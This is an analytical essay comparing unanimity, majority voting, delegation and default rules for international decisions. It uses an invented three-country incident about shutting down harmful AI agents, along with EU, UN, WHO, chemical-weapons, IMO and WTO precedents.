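Severe harm shortens a standoff that has already begun, but it can also cause one. *Adjustments in Different Government Systems* (Spolaore, 2004) finds that a single decision-maker responds to shocks too often, while a system that needs everyone's agreement may fail to respond when it should. *Fiscal Adjustments and Sovereign Default in Different Government Systems* (Fonseca) extends Spolaore's model to two groups with unequal costs.

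In a made-up example of the extended model, an incident harms Arland and Belmark equally unless they act. Acting costs each country 2, and one of them must also carry an extra burden, which is either 3 for Belmark if it closes its data centres or 6 for Arland if its company recalls the agents. Closing the data centres costs the two countries 7 in total, so it is worthwhile if each would otherwise suffer harm of more than 3.5.

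| Harm to each country if nobody acts | Best for the two together | Arland decides alone | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | no action | no action | no action |
| 2 to 3.5 | no action | action | no action |
| 3.5 to 5 | action | action | no action |
| 5 to 8 | action | action | action at once |
| Above 8 | action | action | action after a standoff |

Arland acts too readily when it decides alone, because it leaves the extra burden to Belmark. When both must agree, nothing happens until the harm exceeds 5, above which Belmark would rather close its data centres than endure the incident. Between 5 and 8, Arland would still refuse to carry the extra burden, so Belmark has no reason to wait. Above 8, either country would carry it if necessary, so each waits for the other.

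Spolaore's model also includes a system with an agenda setter. If Arland wrote the proposal, the standoff above 8 would disappear. Belmark would accept the closure of its data centres because a veto would leave it worse off. So a council can keep all its vetoes and still sometimes avoid a war of attrition by deciding beforehand who drafts the order.

Fearon cautions that such models allow only a few possible deals, whereas real negotiators can usually split the difference. In standard models where both sides know everything and can make any offer, they agree immediately. When they have private information, long standoffs become possible again, but theorists cannot say in general how likely they are. The formula *v*/(2*c*) therefore helps show what lengthens a delay, but it is much less useful for predicting when the sides will agree.

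### Delay without any disagreement

A unanimity rule can be slow even when nobody is bargaining. A government that supports a proposal may still need its lawyers, ministries and perhaps a parliamentary committee to approve the text, and the council has to wait for the slowest member to finish.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 27 governments each take two days on average to clear a text. They work independently, and their times follow an exponential distribution, so most reply quickly and a few reply very late. The average wait for all 27 replies is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/27), or about 7.8 days. The average wait for the first 15 is about 1.6 days, and 15 states are enough for an EU qualified majority if together they have enough of the EU's population.

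Most of the difference comes from the last few governments. The final three account for 3.7 of the 7.8 days, including two days for the last one alone. A rule that needed only 26 of the 27 governments would cut the average to 5.8 days. Doubling the council to 54 members would add only about 1.4 days, so in this example the number of members matters less than how long each one takes. Real governments are less independent than the example assumes, since some wait to see what their neighbours do.

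A silence procedure with a three-day limit would cut the wait to three days, but about six of the 27 governments would consent to a text before they had finished checking it.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell this kind of delay from holding out. Arland spent a week asking for its own tests, perhaps to extract concessions or perhaps to check whether Corvia's engineers were right. Fearon lists technical disagreement and the need to build support at home as separate causes of delay. A government that asks for money, exemptions or help with another dispute is more clearly holding out.

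### The advocates' case

EU governments have recently argued for majority voting with Hungary in mind. Under Viktor Orbán, prime minister until 2026, Hungary blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine during a dispute with Kyiv over the Druzhba oil pipeline (LB.ua, 2026). Ukraine was the country waiting for the money, so the delay probably did Hungary little harm (a low *c* in the formula). Linking the loan to the pipeline also gave Hungary more to gain from refusing (a high *v*). EU countries agreed to release the loan after Orbán lost the April election and Hungary withdrew its objection, according to Info.sk's *Nemecko žiada koniec práva veta v EÚ* (2026).

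That month the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, called for an end to unanimity in EU foreign and security policy. He argued that democracies normally decide by majority and only exceptionally by unanimity, and that the EU should do the same. B1 TV's *Ministrul de externe german cere eliminarea votului unanim* reports that he wanted the change before the current legislative term ends, to make the EU better able to act abroad. mfor.hu's *Von der Leyen véget vetne a vétójognak* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called majority voting an important way to avoid systemic deadlock.

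Eleven governments, including France, Germany and Spain, made a more detailed case in a September 2026 letter to the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas. They still preferred consensus but wanted it to help the EU act. Otherwise, they wrote, "we will have legitimacy but no strength" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*). They argued that a veto does harm even when it protects a legitimate interest, because all members lose influence when the EU cannot use its economic and diplomatic weight in time.

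The letter's proposals go beyond changing the voting rule, and several would directly weaken a holdout's position, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to obstructive vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). Governments would stop linking foreign policy decisions to "substantially unrelated" disputes, which would reduce what they could gain by refusing. They would make more use of constructive abstention, which makes conceding easier because a government can let the others adopt a decision without having to apply it. ANSA reports that a government that used its right to stop a majority vote for vital national reasons would have to explain those reasons in detail, so that the others could look for a solution.

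The advocates have an even stronger argument from economic theory. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) models negotiators who can announce the smallest share they will accept before each round. Some of these announcements become binding, as when a minister cannot back down from a public promise. When every vote is needed, members can together demand more than there is to share, and the round fails. But if a deal can pass without one member, the others can leave out whoever demands too much, so nobody gains by overreaching. Miettinen and Vanberg conclude that unanimity is the only voting rule that causes wasteful delay in this model, since even a rule that requires all members but one avoids it.

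A council might therefore gain most of the benefit by letting a decision pass with one member opposed. That rule would overcome one holdout but not two acting together. The model also concerns dividing a benefit, where it is easier to leave somebody out than it would be in a joint shutdown.

The EU treaty lets national leaders extend majority voting to more areas of foreign policy, excluding decisions with military or defence implications, but only by unanimous agreement. The letter's eleven signatories would also fall short of the fifteen states needed for a qualified majority. Italy and Slovenia did not sign it, although they had joined a group of countries in favour of majority voting in 2023. After ministers discussed the subject, Kallas reported "broad support" for the existing institutions, according to *Informal meeting of Foreign Affairs Ministers (GYMNICH)* from the EEAS, the EU's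 diplomatic service.

### When waiting is worth it

A later agreement is sometimes better for everyone, although advocates of majority voting treat delay as waste. In *Majority Rule in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, Eraslan and Merlo study negotiations in which the amount to be shared changes over time. They find that unanimity leads members to wait when waiting is worthwhile, whereas a majority may settle too soon.

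In their example, three players have either 1 or 2 to share in each round, with equal probability. If they don't agree, they try again in the next round, and they value gains only 1% less for each round of delay. Waiting for the 2 is clearly best. Under unanimity they always wait for it, because each player has to receive a share of any agreement and waiting is worth 0.653 to each of them.

If two votes are enough, the players may take the 1. Anybody offered a share today might be left out tomorrow, which makes a small but certain share attractive. When all three expect such early deals, waiting is worth only 0.495 to each. A proposer can then offer one partner 0.495, keep 0.505 and give the third player nothing. Both members of the majority do at least as well as they would by waiting, but on average the group loses about a quarter of what it would have gained by holding out for the 2. Majority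 rule does not always produce this result, since the same example has a second equilibrium in which the players wait for the 2 and a third in which they sometimes do. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) found support in a laboratory experiment for the prediction that unanimity avoids this kind of haste.

Eraslan and Merlo reach a favourable conclusion about unanimity partly because they assume that players have no secrets and cannot bind themselves to a demand. In the other models, secrets and binding demands produce wasteful standoffs. When the amount to be shared is constant, players in Eraslan and Merlo's kind of model agree in the first round under any voting rule, which is not how real councils behave. Unanimity also does not necessarily protect weaker players. In a later paper, *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*, Eraslan and Merlo (2017)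 show that it can produce more unequal deals than majority rule when some players have more to contribute than others.

Waiting helps a council facing an incident only if it improves the decision faster than the harm grows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Corvia has blamed the wrong agents, that shutting down harmless agents would cause a loss of 50, and that a seven-day test would show whether Corvia is right. Waiting for the result would avoid an average loss of 10 by preventing a mistaken shutdown, but there is an 80% chance that Corvia is right and the agents do seven more days of damage. The test is worth waiting for only if that damage is less than about 1.8 a day.

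## The case for requiring every jurisdiction's consent

Defenders of requiring every government's consent argue that it allows time for better evidence. They also argue that without this rule, powerful states would stay out, and outvoted governments would ignore decisions or bear the burden of choices that others made.

### The bargain at San Francisco

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave every member a veto, which meant up to 15 vetoes in its Council and 58 in its Assembly (James 2023, *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*). Its designers intended the veto partly to reassure the US Senate, but the treaty still fell well short of the required two-thirds majority. Critics objected to Article X, which committed members to defend one another's territory whatever the League's bodies later decided. A veto over later decisions does little to reassure a state that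 fears obligations in the treaty itself.

When the great powers planned the UN, their leaders all wanted a veto, but they disagreed about whether a permanent member could use it in a dispute it was party to. British and American diplomats thought it should not be able to. The Soviet Union, which expected few friends on the Council, insisted that it could. American leaders then began to see advantages in the Soviet position. President Roosevelt worried about a quarrel with Mexico in which the United States would have no vote. The powers compromised in February 1945. A party to a dispute would have to abstain on proposals for a peaceful settlement, but a permanent member could veto the use of force against itself.

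The four governments that sponsored the 1945 San Francisco conference wrote in a statement that the permanent members of the UN Security Council "could not be expected" to accept a duty to act on a decision they had opposed. They also wanted the veto to cover investigations, because an investigation might begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement.

President Truman later wrote that no arrangement without the veto would have passed the Senate, which approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. The contrast with the League is good evidence that powerful states care about being able to refuse, but weaker evidence of how much power to refuse they need, because a state's declared minimum may be a bargaining position. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded a veto even over what the Council could discuss, and the US secretary of state thought the conference would have failed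 if Stalin had backed him. But on 6 June Stalin told an American envoy that the matter was insignificant, and gave way.

James argues that the number of vetoes could easily have been different. France at first planned to do without a permanent seat, and Roosevelt wanted the others to consider one for Brazil. James thinks only the American, British and Soviet vetoes were indispensable. The Australian delegate, Herbert Evatt, accepted a veto on military action because the big powers would do the fighting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

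The San Francisco precedent therefore supports giving a veto to states the organisation cannot do without, but not to every state, since dozens of founding members joined without one. By the same reasoning, Arland and Belmark have a strong claim to a veto over a shutdown, because the company and its data centres are there. Corvia's claim is weaker because it has nothing to switch off.

States also join many organisations that can outvote them. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) cites a count of 266 intergovernmental organisations, 35% of which required unanimity in their highest body. It also cites the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, who argue that states accept majority voting more readily where decisions cannot harm them much. Their argument suggests that Arland would be less willing to accept majority voting on whether to shut down a major AI company,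 since a shutdown could do it great harm.

An agreement could also start without the powerful states. *The Three Thresholds, UN Does NOT Suffice*, by the newsletter writer bryanehall, offers the International Criminal Court as a model. In 1998, 120 states voted to create the court, although the United States and China opposed it. No great power can veto its arrest warrants, but it depends on governments to carry them out. A shutdown order would have the same weakness if Arland stayed outside the agreement.

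### Complying after losing a vote

Even if Arland joins, it may refuse to carry out a decision it voted against. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rule is best when no court or police force can compel a member to comply. (The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2006.)

In the model, members face a long series of yes-or-no decisions about joint action. Each action works only if everyone takes part, and it benefits all members equally. For some members the cost exceeds the benefit, and each member knows only its own cost. The members choose a voting rule at the start, before they know which actions they will favor.

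Suppose a joint shutdown brings each of the three countries a benefit of 10, and costs a supporter 4 and an opponent 15, so a supporter gains 6 and an opponent loses 5. With two supporters and one opponent, the three countries together gain 7. With one supporter and two opponents, they lose 4. If a court could enforce the result, the best rule would be to require two votes out of three.

Without a court, the outvoted country can avoid its loss of 5 by refusing to take part. The others then stop cooperating for good, so it gives up its expected gains from later decisions. If each country is equally likely to be for or against a shutdown each time, the two-out-of-three rule gives each an average of 1.625 per decision. If a government gives the next decision a weight of *δ* relative to the present one, all later decisions together are worth 1.625 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*). The outvoted country complies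 only if that is at least 5, which requires a *δ* of about 0.75 or more.

Below that level, the majority rule stops working and unanimity is the best the countries can do. Unanimity is worth only 0.75 per decision, because the countries miss every shutdown that one of them opposes. But it needs no enforcement, since no country has to act against its own interest.

No compromise between the two rules helps. Maggi and Morelli show that raising the threshold does not reduce an outvoted member's temptation to defect until the threshold reaches unanimity. The all-but-one rule stops a single government from blocking a decision, but that government can still refuse to carry it out.

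The weight *δ* is higher when governments are stable and decisions are frequent. If governments discount the future by 5% a year, majority rule in this example lasts only if a decision comes up at least once every five and a half years. A council that meets only for rare disasters may therefore need unanimity. If it also made routine decisions, its members would have more to lose from a quarrel.

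Several other results help in choosing a rule:

- Countries that usually agree can sustain majority voting more easily. That is surprising, because they would also find unanimity less of a burden, but their cooperation is worth more and so defecting costs more. In the example, the required *δ* falls towards 0.63 as their preferences become more alike.
- Compensation helps. If the two supporters each pay the outvoted country 1, the required *δ* falls to about 0.65. The supporters might refuse to pay, though, and a country that favours a shutdown might vote against it in the hope of being the one that gets paid.
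- An organisation may need unanimity for sensitive matters even if it can use majority voting for technical ones, roughly as the EU does.
- As an organisation grows, it may become able to switch from unanimity to majority voting, but in the model it never pays to switch back.

The model also assumes that no country expects to lose more often than the others. Arland, which hosts the company, probably would expect to, so it would gain less from future votes and have more reason to defect. That strengthens the case for its veto. The case is weaker if the model is wrong to assume that every country must take part. For example, Arland's refusal would matter less if Belmark's data centres could stop most of the harm alone. In an extension of the model, Maggi and Morelli find that when a smaller group can act usefully, the members who vote yes can go ahead as a "coalition of the willing".

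Delay is missing altogether. A vote in the model can block a useful shutdown, but it can never make one late.

### Protecting the country that pays

Some decisions benefit a majority only because a minority bears the losses. Suppose a shutdown would leave Corvia better off by 10 units and Belmark by 1, but Arland worse off by 20. Two of the three countries would vote for it, although the three together would lose 9. Arland's veto would prevent this loss. Buchanan and Tullock had this benefit in mind when they wrote that external costs fall to zero under unanimity.

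If the shutdown cost Arland only 5, Corvia could pay Arland 6 to consent, and both would be better off. Requiring consent but allowing compensation therefore lets worthwhile decisions through and blocks wasteful ones, at least when the countries can agree on a price. But Arland might hold out for 9, and haggling takes time.

A right to leave offers some of the same protection as a veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states join organisations when they can leave freely if policy turns against them. In their analysis of organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted vote than where they decided unanimously. That suggests governments treat exit as a partial substitute for a veto. Exit protects states better against slow changes in policy than in emergencies. Arland could leave the agreement after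 a shutdown, but it could not recover the days its company had lost.

### Three agencies and a false alarm

A veto also gives a council more than one chance to notice a mistake. Suppose each of the three countries has a technical agency that examines AI systems suspected of being dangerous. Each agency recognises a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless system 10% of the time, and the agencies' errors are independent.

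If a shutdown requires all three agencies to raise the alarm, the chance of detecting a real danger is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The last two columns of the table show each rule's results for 1,000 suspected systems, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Alarms needed for a shutdown | Real dangers detected | False alarms | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems shut down |
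|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 49 | 1 |
| Any two | 89.6% | 2.8% | 10 | 25 |
| Any one | 99.2% | 27.1% | 1 | 244 |

Requiring three alarms instead of two spares about 24 harmless systems from shutdown but misses an additional 38 or so dangerous ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrongful shutdown does at least 1.6 times as much damage as a missed dangerous system.

This protection depends heavily on the agencies making their assessments independently. If all three rely on Corvia's logs, they could all be misled by the same faulty log. If they always made the same mistakes, they would detect 80% of dangers and have a false alarm rate of 10% under every rule, and the extra approvals would only add delay. Arland's request to run its own tests was therefore more useful than a second look at Corvia's evidence would have been.

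A government's consent is also different from its agency's opinion. To protect the company, Arland's ministers might refuse a shutdown even after their own agency had confirmed the danger. A council could require a second laboratory to confirm the finding without giving any minister a veto.

### Why an agency might vote against its own evidence

The table assumes that each agency votes according to its own test. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that jurors who all want the right verdict may not vote this way under unanimity. One juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that, if the vote matters, everyone else has seen signs of guilt and is probably right.

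The same reasoning applies to the agencies. Suppose they all want the right decision, regard the two kinds of error as equally bad, and start out thinking a suspected system is as likely to be dangerous as not. Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 8, and each clean test divides them by 4.5. If two agencies have raised honest alarms and the third agency's test is clean, the odds of danger are still about 14 to 1, so the third should vote for a shutdown too.

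If every agency thinks like this, an agency with a clean test still ends up voting for a shutdown about 34% of the time, which makes a vote for a shutdown weaker evidence of danger. Under unanimity, the agencies then detect 65.6% of dangers and raise false alarms 6.9% of the time. Both figures are worse than under the two-out-of-three rule, where each agency can sensibly vote according to its own test.

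Unanimity compares even less favourably as members are added. With 27 such agencies, it would detect about 65% of dangers and have a false-alarm rate of about 14%, which is worse than relying on a single agency. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that as a jury grows, the chance of error falls towards zero under other voting rules but not under unanimity.

Unanimity is still the right rule when two alarms and one clean test are too little evidence for a shutdown. In this example, that is true if fewer than about one in fifteen suspected systems is dangerous. In that case, an agency with a clean test has good reason to vote no, and the very low false-alarm rate in the table is realistic.

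People do vote strategically in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The model predicted individual votes well but group decisions less accurately.

The agencies might solve the problem by discussing their results before the vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds discussion and mistrials to the jury model. According to Bouton and colleagues, Coughlan finds that a jury that can vote repeatedly may use all its information under unanimity, but may need many votes to do so. A jury that relies on discussion needs members with very similar aims. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some had thought.

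Governments may also withhold what they know. Before the Rwandan genocide of 1994, several important actors had intelligence about militia training and weapons caches, but Bouton and colleagues note that nobody shared it with the Security Council when it made its key decisions.

### A majority with a veto

Bouton and colleagues propose a rule that keeps the veto but gives members a milder way to object. Each member can consent, dissent or veto, and a proposal passes if enough members consent and nobody vetoes it. An agency whose test found no problem can then dissent to register its doubts about a shutdown without blocking it.

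In the main example given by Bouton and colleagues, three voters each receive evidence that is right two thirds of the time. If they all want the same thing, a majority rule with a veto reaches the right decision about 74% of the time, compared with 65% under unanimity. A voter who opposes the proposal whatever the evidence can block it under either rule. Nobody is therefore worse off under majority with a veto, which should make it easier for governments to accept. The model also allows for the possibility that voters might still behave as they do under unanimity, but the researchers' laboratory experiments strongly favoured majority with a veto.

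The Security Council already works in a similar way, because a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Between 1946 and 1997 the Council adopted 300 resolutions, more than 28% of its total, that at least one of the five permanent members did not support. One of them, in December 1973, passed with all five abstaining.

This rule could also reduce the delay caused by checking. A government that needed more time could dissent and let the others proceed, if it was willing to give up its chance to veto. The rule would do little to stop a government from holding out for a concession, because the threat of a veto would be as strong as before.

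### When the harm cannot be undone

If delay itself causes permanent harm, such as deaths in Corvia's hospitals, the argument from false alarms weakens the most. In the example with 1,000 systems, shutting down on any single alarm becomes better than waiting for two once a missed danger does about 23 times as much damage as a wrongful shutdown. Letting patients die could easily be that much worse than suspending harmless agents for a few days, and further tests can end the suspension. The argument remains as strong for irreversible steps, such as deleting a system and all its records.

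Protecting the minority also becomes a weaker reason to block action. If Arland's loss is mostly money, the others can repay it later, but they cannot compensate Corvia's dead. Arland would still have a strong claim to that payment and to a say over measures that would destroy its company.

The compliance argument holds when the response needs the unwilling state's help, but it is weaker if the danger threatens that state too. In the earlier voting example, raising every country's benefit from a shutdown from 10 to 14 cuts an opponent's loss from 5 to 1. The *δ* needed for the two-out-of-three rule falls from 0.75 to about 0.22, so even a fairly short-sighted government would comply. But if all the harm falls on Corvia, Arland's incentives stay the same and a majority vote may achieve nothing.

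The argument about participation holds up best, because governments decide whether to join before any incident happens. It supports only the vetoes needed to bring in indispensable states, and there is good reason to keep the number of vetoes small. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, find that negotiators under unanimity can avoid wasteful standoffs only if there are few enough parties and the demands they make publicly are likely enough to bind them.

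## The case for letting someone act before everyone agrees

Whether a council needs a majority or unanimity, the harm continues until it votes. Supporters of a different approach care less about how many votes a decision needs than about what happens before the vote and who may act first. Under their approach, Belmark could suspend the agents in the invented incident while the ministers argued.

In the earlier example of a seven-day test, the agents had a 20% chance of being harmless, and waiting for the result was better than an immediate shutdown if dangerous agents did less than about 1.8 of damage a day. Suppose Belmark can instead suspend the agents for the week of the test, and that this causes a loss of 5 if they are harmless. The average loss is 1, so suspending them is better than waiting if dangerous agents would do more than about 0.18 of damage a day. But the suspension has to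 end if the test shows the agents are harmless. If Corvia could prolong it by refusing consent, Arland would again risk the full loss from a wrongful shutdown.

The default outcome can also matter more than the size of the majority. The table applies five rules to a 40-member body, and its last column covers the case where 20 members favour an action and the other 20 never reply.

| Rule | Opponents needed to stop the action | Result if 20 approve and 20 never reply |
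|---|---|---|
| Every member must accept | 1 | no action |
| Two thirds must accept | 14 | no action |
| Accepted unless more than a third object | 14 | action |
| Goes ahead unless three quarters vote to stop it | 30 | action |
| Goes ahead unless all vote to stop it | 40 | action |

Fourteen determined opponents can stop the action whether two thirds must accept it or more than a third must object. The two rules differ in how they treat governments that never answer, often because an official hasn't dealt with the text.

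### An official who can declare an emergency

Under Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the director-general of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. The director-general first consults the country where the outbreak began. If the two don't agree within 48 hours, a committee of experts advises the director-general, who then makes the final decision. No government can veto it, including the government of the affected country.

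The director-general can then issue temporary recommendations, for example on travel and trade. They lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them, and governments may ignore them. These limits probably help explain why so many states accepted the arrangement. An official who could close airports would be more useful in an outbreak, but few governments would agree to give anyone that power.

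Delegation removes the wait for the slowest government, but it makes the response depend on one person's willingness to act. Critics accused the WHO, for example, of hesitating during the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

### Inspections that begin unless a council stops them

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The head of the organisation that runs the convention checks the request and sends a team, and the accused state may get only 12 hours' notice of its arrival. The organisation's Executive Council also receives the request, but its deliberations may not delay the inspectors. It can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accusing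 state nor the accused state may vote.

The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both countries in the dispute sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them decline to stop it or can't get instructions from their capitals in time. The short deadline therefore hinders members who want to stop the inspection, rather than those who want action, as short deadlines usually do.

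The accused state has some protection. It may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the convention, and the council must consider whether a state that abused the procedure should pay for the inspection.

A rule that is hard to block is of little use if governments don't invoke it. For more than two decades after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, no government requested a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies launched air strikes on 14 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Governments may have held back because a request could expose their intelligence sources, or because they would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

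### Counting silence as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, changed its default rule for bringing amendments into force after repeated failures. Its members adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few governments formally accepted them. Many of the governments that didn't accept them probably had no objection and never completed the paperwork.

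Under tacit acceptance, the remedy described in IMO's *Conventions*, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object first. The 1974 safety convention sets out its procedure in Article VIII, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (acts.co.za, 1951) reproduces. A committee adopts an amendment by two thirds of the governments present and voting. Governments then have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to as little as one. The amendment fails only if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends for everyone except the objectors, and any other government can give itself an extra year to comply.

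The drafters limited this to technical rules. Changes to the convention's main articles still need express acceptance by two thirds of the members.

According to the IMO, amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. That is much better than amendments never taking effect, but far too slow for an emergency. Arland, Belmark and Corvia could use tacit acceptance to keep their shutdown rules up to date as AI agents change, though not to order a particular shutdown.

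Tacit acceptance also gives opponents a strong reason to fight an amendment before adoption, since they have little chance of stopping it afterwards. In April 2025 an IMO committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would charge ships for emissions above set limits. Professional Mariner's *IMO delays adoption of Net-Zero Framework for one year* reports that the vote was 63 to 16 and that the Trump administration later threatened tariffs and sanctions to stop the plan. Formal adoption was due in October, and the rules would then have taken effect in late 2027.

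*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping industry association BIMCO, describes the October meeting. Some governments proposed that the framework should need explicit acceptance, which would have restored the old default. Because the text contained fixed dates from 2028, slow ratification could have made some requirements retroactive. Members came close to voting on this proposal, but Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. That motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial amendments in the same package, including one on ship pollution in the north-east Atlantic.

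IMO (2025) announced that members would spend the year working "towards consensus", although adoption needs only two thirds of the votes. They did not reach it. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that when the committee met again in late November 2026, it used the day reserved for the postponed vote for ordinary business, and that some delegations now argued that compulsory payments fell outside the treaty. The committee then approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) puts the start of the measures at 2029 at the earliest, instead of 2027.

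No government had a veto at any stage. Opponents who had lost heavily in April needed only a postponement, and in October they found a majority for one. But the same session in 2026 agreed on new certification rules for ship engines from July 2028 and stricter checks on ballast water from May 2029, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Ο Διεθνής Ναυτιλιακός Οργανισμός (ΙΜΟ) βάζει στο τραπέζι νέο πλαίσιο*. Tacit acceptance still seems to work for the technical changes it was meant for, but it cannot get a proposal through when governments seriously disagree about it.

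### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires consensus to stop a case. All its members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which takes most decisions by ordinary consensus. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a country with a complaint can ask this body for a three-person panel to judge it. The accused country can block the request at the first meeting. At the second, the body must set up the panel unless it decides by consensus not to, and the complainant can prevent that consensus by itself. If the two sides can't agree on the panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them, who then has 10 days to do so.

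The same reversed consensus applies to adopting rulings. According to Beijing Review's *WTO Dispute Settlement Process* (2013), members must adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals, and must adopt the ruling on an appeal unless they decide by consensus within 30 days not to. Adoption is practically automatic because the winner would have to agree to reject the ruling. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, the loser could block a ruling.

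The rule still works at the start of a case. TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 the WTO agreed to set up a panel on the EU's carbon border charge after Russia's second request. On 24 November the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs, but this will gain it only a short delay if Brazil asks again.

One government can block appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, because they require ordinary consensus. The body, which hears appeals from countries that lose before a panel, has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. The United States blocked appointments until fewer than three members remained. Since 11 December 2019, according to EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding resolution of disputes with a right of appeal.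 WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused.

A government that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the ruling never becomes final. Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that this has happened to most panel reports. In February 2026, the United States appealed a panel ruling on some of its tax credits this way, at the same meeting where it blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time (Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By vetoing appointments, one country has in effect given every losing country a veto over its own case, the kind of veto that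 reversed consensus was supposed to abolish.

The main objection to changing the default is that a government that loses its veto at one stage can look for another stage where it still has one, and using it there may do more damage. The United States argues that the Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted, and it lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In April 2026, the US Trade Representative's office was still saying that nobody had addressed its main concerns (*U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). Reversed consensus had left members almost no way to reject a ruling they thought wrong, so blocking appointments to the Appellate Body was one of the few forms of pressure left. A rule that let three quarters of the members overturn a ruling might have given the United States a safer way to object. But 132 members now want to restore the Appellate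 Body, so the United States would probably have lost most such votes.

Supporters of the system reply that much of it has survived. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system is not functioning, and members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). New cases show that governments still find the first stage useful, perhaps because a panel's findings help them negotiate, but not that losers comply.

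A better reply is that the designers left one stage, appointments to the Appellate Body, open to a veto. When countries can't agree on who should sit on a panel, the director-general chooses. If the same rule had applied to the Appellate Body, an American refusal would have delayed each appointment by weeks instead of emptying the body. In October 2026 members discussed another repair, making panel reports final, which would remove the appeal stage where cases now get stuck. But the United States might have refused to join a court whose judges it could not block, or might have ignored its rulings. So the WTO's experience is a good reason to check every stage of a procedure for vetoes, including appointments and budgets, and a weaker reason to give up on changing defaults.

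### Going ahead without the unwilling

Some European procedures let willing governments proceed without the others. In EU foreign policy, a government can use constructive abstention by formally declaring that it will not apply a decision. It must still accept that the decision commits the EU, and it must not undermine it. Cyprus did this in 2008 over the EU's mission in Kosovo. The procedure sets no deadline, and no decision takes effect by default. A decision fails if the governments abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and represent at least a third of the EU's population. Any government can still vote against it.

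Constructive abstention would be an easy way for Arland to avoid a quarrel, since Belmark could suspend the agents without Arland having to do anything. But the company could then move the agents to servers in Arland. Constructive abstention works better for missions and payments that a few members can skip than for a shutdown that must cover every place where the agents could run.

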